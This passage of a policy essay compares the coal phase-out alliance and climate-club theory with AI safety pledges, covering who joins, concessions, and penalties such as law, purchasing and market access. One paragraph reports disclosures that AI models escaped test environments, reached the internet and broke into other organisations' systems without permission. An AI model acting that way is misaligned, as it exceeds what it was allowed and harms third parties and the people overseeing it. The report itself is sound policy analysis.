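Evidence on who joins is less encouraging for the theory. *Moving beyond coal* (2019) compared 38 countries and found two combinations of conditions that almost always went with membership. One was having a plan to phase out coal and being a climate leader, and the other was having a plan and no strong coal industry. Since both combinations include a plan, many members had probably decided to give up coal before they joined. The study recommends that the alliance do more than recruit, for example by offering technical help.

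### Why agreements without penalties stay small or shallow

The argument against starting with a small group is that every member has a reason to leave. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) illustrates this with a game in which each country can keep 5 for itself or contribute, which gives 2 to every country, including the contributor. A country therefore gets 3 more by not contributing, whatever the others do.

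With ten countries, each gets 20 if all contribute and 5 if none does. Yet whatever the others do, a country is better off by 3 if it doesn't contribute, because it keeps its 5 and loses only the 2 it would have received from its own contribution.

Suppose that some countries sign an agreement and contribute only when doing so makes the members better off as a group. Two members would get 4 each by contributing, less than the 5 each could keep, so they don't contribute. Three members would get 6 each, so they contribute.

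| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Does it stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5, because the other two stop contributing | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | 11, because the other three carry on | No |
| 10 | 20 | 23, because the other nine carry on | No |

The agreement therefore settles at three members, however many countries there are. It achieves 30% of the possible gain if there are ten countries, but 3% if there are a hundred. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) similarly concludes, from two more general models, that agreements achieve little when no outside authority can enforce them.

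Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, reports that studies of climate agreements almost universally find that only small coalitions hold together, which he calls the "small coalition paradox." In his example, ten identical countries form five pairs, and their average carbon price is only a fifth of the efficient level. Larger groups fall apart because their members ask more of one another, which makes leaving more tempting.

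An agreement can attract nearly every country by asking for very little. According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), nearly every country had joined the UN's 1992 climate convention and every member complied with it, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions. Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to attract countries, make them comply and demand large cuts, and that it is easy to design one that does only one or two of these.

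### Adding a cost for staying out

Nordhaus's solution is a club whose members charge a tariff on everything they import from non-members. He calculates that low tariffs would attract most countries as long as the club's carbon price was no more than $50 a tonne. If every other region belonged to the club and charged a 2% tariff, staying out would cost the United States about $10 billion a year.

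Suppose each member in the ten-country game can impose a penalty of 0.5 on each outsider without reducing its own payoff. If there are four members, an outsider loses 2, which is less than the 3 it saves by not contributing, so it stays out. If there are seven, it loses 3.5, so it joins, and so do the other outsiders.

The club struggles to grow until it reaches a tipping point of seven members, after which no country wants to stay out. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2011) calls a group whose move can shift everyone else a "tipping set". The early movers in Hale's theory work similarly, but they make joining easier instead of making refusal harder. The practical disagreement is about whether example alone can get a group past the tipping point.

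The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is a successful agreement that penalized countries for staying out. It banned members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, and it took effect only once enough countries had joined. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that the trade ban led some countries to join because others already had.

A serious weakness of penalties is that they can provoke retaliation. Nordhaus assumes that countries first agree not to retaliate against the club's tariffs, but Barrett and Dannenberg reply that nobody has reason to believe such a promise. They also tested penalties in a laboratory game in which groups voted on whether to link trade to the public good. Groups that needed a majority to impose the link tried it less often than groups in which one vote was enough, but they coordinated more successfully and did better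 overall.

A club can also set different requirements for different members. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, models a club whose second tier of countries must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price or face tariffs. In the model, the stable first tier consists of only the United States and the EU, but the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without cooperation.

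### Why the large coal users joined

With 65 national members, the coal alliance is much larger than Barrett's theory would suggest for a demanding agreement without penalties. But many of those members had no coal plants to close, so the number that committed to closing any is much smaller. Most of the growth in the alliance's coverage came from Germany, the United States and South Korea, which had plenty of coal to give up.

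All three had reasons to use less coal that had little to do with the alliance. Germany had reached its decision at home. According to the Powering Past Coal Alliance, the United States had not built a coal plant for more than a decade when it joined, and expected to close more than half of its peak capacity within several years. Carbon Brief's *What we learned about coal phaseout by studying 15 countries* found that countries with phase-out targets, including Germany and the United States, were mostly rich and administratively capable, and that most had liberalised energy markets, in which cheaper renewable energy tends to displace coal. Hale would count the falling price of renewables as a result of earlier countries' efforts, but it would have fallen for Germany and the United States whether or not they joined the alliance.

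South Korea, which still relied heavily on coal when it joined, is better evidence for the optimistic theory that a partial pledge draws in the largest players. But no published account seems to show how much the alliance influenced South Korea's promises.

The terms on which large coal users joined are as important as their names.

| Country | Year joined | Its own date for ending coal power | The alliance's deadline |
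|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2019 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Czechia | 2023 | 2033 | 2030 |
| Kosovo | 2023 | 2050, to be brought forward | 2040 |
| United States | 2023 | None, but a target of carbon-free power by 2035 | 2030 |
| South Korea | 2025 | 2040 for 40 plants, none for the other 21 | 2030 |

Every country in the table joined with a coal phase-out date later than the alliance's deadline or with no firm date. The organisers relaxed the admission rule in the month Germany joined, and began accepting governments without a finished plan. They did not weaken the declaration, and made it stricter in 2022. The timing doesn't prove that they changed the rule for Germany, but a reviewer who compared only the wording of the declaration would miss the concession.

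Looser terms may still have been worthwhile. Kosovo gets 95% of its electricity from coal, so a 2030 or 2040 deadline might have kept it out, and it agreed to work with the alliance on setting an earlier date. Such a concession helps only if the country then adopts an earlier date, which Germany has not done.

### A forecast of membership

The computer simulation by Bi and colleagues that estimated leakage also forecast which countries would join. In its main scenario, 35 of the 38 OECD countries had at least a 50% chance of membership by 2025. The forecast was fairly accurate, as 35 of the 43 countries in the OECD or the EU had joined by the end of 2023, though Japan and Australia still have not.

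Bi and colleagues forecast much lower odds for the rest of the world. They put the chance that every country joins below 5% (about 2% in their discussion section), assuming that economies develop at a moderate pace and governments don't otherwise strengthen their climate policies.

China's chance of joining by 2045 passed 50% in the scenario in which the world's coal capacity fell by 10% between 2020 and 2025, but not in the one in which it rose by 13%. Indonesia's chance fell below 5% in the scenario with rising capacity. New plants leave a country more dependent on coal and so less likely to join. The largest coal users may therefore make joining harder for themselves by building plants while an alliance waits for its example to work.

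The simulation also contradicts part of the optimistic theory. When more OECD countries joined, other countries generally became less likely to join, because members' lower coal use led others to burn more coal for power. However, a forecast based only on income and coal use cannot account for diplomatic pressure or embarrassment, and Bi and colleagues say that stronger norms would improve the odds.

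Stricter terms can also make it harder for a pledge to attract members. Bi and colleagues suspect that the founders limited the declaration to electricity partly to attract as many members as possible. Their results show how much that choice could reduce the pledge's effect. The table gives the share of the gap in coal use up to 2100, between existing policies and a path to 1.5°C of warming, that each version of the pledge closes.

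| What the pledge covers | China joins | China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Coal power only | About 1% | None |
| All coal | 52% | About 30% |

Organisers would have good reason to consider what they give up to gain each large signatory, even if the broader pledge attracted far fewer countries than assumed in the simulation.

### When a signature outlasts the commitment

The United States shows another way in which a large party's membership can mislead: its signature has outlasted its commitment.

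A government loses nothing by leaving the Powering Past Coal Alliance or by staying in it, so a hostile one can ignore the alliance without withdrawing. The Trump administration did withdraw from the Just Energy Transition Partnerships, but those involved American money, and the alliance asks for none.

Binding treaties have a similar problem when nobody is willing to enforce them. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries, but Barrett reports that the ratifying government never adopted the policies needed to comply. By 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target, and the next government abandoned the target.

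An outdated signature may still have some value, since American campaigners can point to it and a later government could resume the commitment without rejoining. But there is little sign that it has restrained the current government. Organisers could reduce the confusion by asking each new government to reaffirm the pledge and listing separately those that don't reply.

The same applies to companies, whose policies can change faster than governments do. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy does not necessarily violate the Seoul text, but readers can't learn of the change from the company's signature.

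### How the AI pledges have grown

The AI pledges are much younger than the coal alliance, so they have had less time to attract companies that stayed out. Three developments look like growth. Four companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, Chinese companies wrote their own commitments, and Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord after refusing all or part of the EU Code.

| Development | Who accepted new commitments | How the text compares |
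|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments grow from 16 to 20 | Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI | Apparently unchanged |
| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | DeepSeek and 15 others, plus Zhipu | No promise to halt, more on data security and open-source models |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies, including Meta and xAI | No threshold for stopping, but outside audits and board oversight |

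The growth of the Seoul commitments is the simplest case. The organisers do not seem to have weakened the text to attract the four companies that joined later. But only one of the four, MiniMax, was among the fifteen developers, and the largest developers outside the pledge did not join.

The Chinese commitments fit Hale's theory better. Singer found their wording so close to the Seoul text, and in places identical, that the Seoul text probably inspired them. Companies that would not sign a foreign pledge, or that its organisers had failed to persuade, thus accepted much of its content at home. The Chinese text omits the promise to halt, but it includes more protection for data and critical infrastructure, as well as safeguards for open-source models, a particular strength of the Chinese companies.

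Whether the Chinese commitments count as drawing in the largest developers depends on the danger. A two-tier arrangement like Iverson's could treat them as a lower tier, with testing and reporting but no promise to halt. That might work for harms that add up across developers. It would work badly for preventing models from helping with weapons, because an attacker would choose a capable model from the lower tier.

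Signing up Meta and xAI was less of a success for the accord than it first appears. Both had already signed a voluntary pledge in Seoul. Meta's chief executive also wrote the accord's first draft and could leave out anything the company would have refused to sign, so no one had to soften a finished text to win Meta over. Still, the accord's outside audits go further than anything in the Seoul text, so Meta did not simply choose the weakest possible version.

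Recent accidents may explain the signatures better than the example set by other companies does. Mascellino links the accord's wording on unintended hacking to disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. A company that has had such an incident has its own reasons to promise better controls.

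Weakening a text does not guarantee signatures either. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a declaration that Perlo (2025) calls "watery" in *After Paris*. A concession to one large party can also drive away another. Perlo points out that the Kyoto Protocol exempted China from cutting emissions, which turned American politicians against the treaty. Barrett adds that after the United States refused to ratify, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb as a condition of ratifying. Each concession kept countries in the treaty but reduced what it achieved.

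An AI pledge that exempted Chinese companies from halting could have the same effect on American ones. But Perlo also warns against taking the comparison too far. Rivalry over AI involves national security in a way that arguments over China's emissions did not, which makes a deal harder, though having most of the computing power in a few countries could make it easier.

### What could bring in the absentees

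None of the four AI pledges seems to penalise companies for not signing, so on Nordhaus's theory the absent developers have little reason to join. Governments have at least three ways to change that: law, public purchasing and access to markets.

#### Law

Law works most directly because it doesn't depend on companies signing. The EU's AI Act binds Meta, and any Chinese company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not they have signed the EU Code.

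This also means the Act gives companies only a weak reason to sign, since a company that complies in some other way pays no penalty. Another limit is that the Act imposes no duties on a developer that stays out of Europe, and a model that European users download from elsewhere may be hard to control if its developer has no office or customers in the EU.

Chinese law could reach the companies that European law does not. According to Singer, working groups of the industry alliance behind the Chinese commitments made recommendations and drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and this work became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the safety commitments also became the basis for law, that law would bind Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent without any of them joining a Western pledge. The promise to halt would still be missing unless the government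 added it.

#### Public purchasing

A government could penalise outsiders without a tariff by buying AI services only from signatories. Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club suggest when this would work: members must gain from belonging, and excluding others must cost little. The US government is a large customer of Microsoft and Amazon, so requiring its AI suppliers to sign the White House Accord would give both companies a strong reason to sign. The requirement would not attract DeepSeek, which has little prospect of selling to the US government.

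A government's threat to stop buying from companies that don't sign is hard to believe if the government depends on their cloud services. A rule that rewards signing alone would also attract companies that don't intend to keep the promise, so it would be better to require an audit report as well as the signature.

#### Market access

Closing a market to non-signatories comes closest to Nordhaus's tariff, and could in principle affect any developer that wants foreign customers. It suits AI less well than steel or cars, because customs officers can stop a shipment of goods but people can freely copy a downloadable model. The targeted country might also retaliate against the other side's technology companies, as Barrett and Dannenberg would expect.

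To draw a developer into a pledge, a penalty also has to end when the developer joins. American export controls deny Chinese developers many of the best chips, but signing a safety pledge would not restore their access. The controls may slow these companies down, but they don't give the companies a reason to sign. Offering chips in return for verified safety measures would give them one, but it would also strengthen a competitor.

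The United States could make such an offer only as part of a wider agreement with China. The two governments held talks on AI in autumn 2026, but nothing made public so far appears to require any Chinese developer to meet a safety obligation. An agreement with the Chinese government could achieve more than separate appeals to the companies, because that government influences Chinese industry initiatives.
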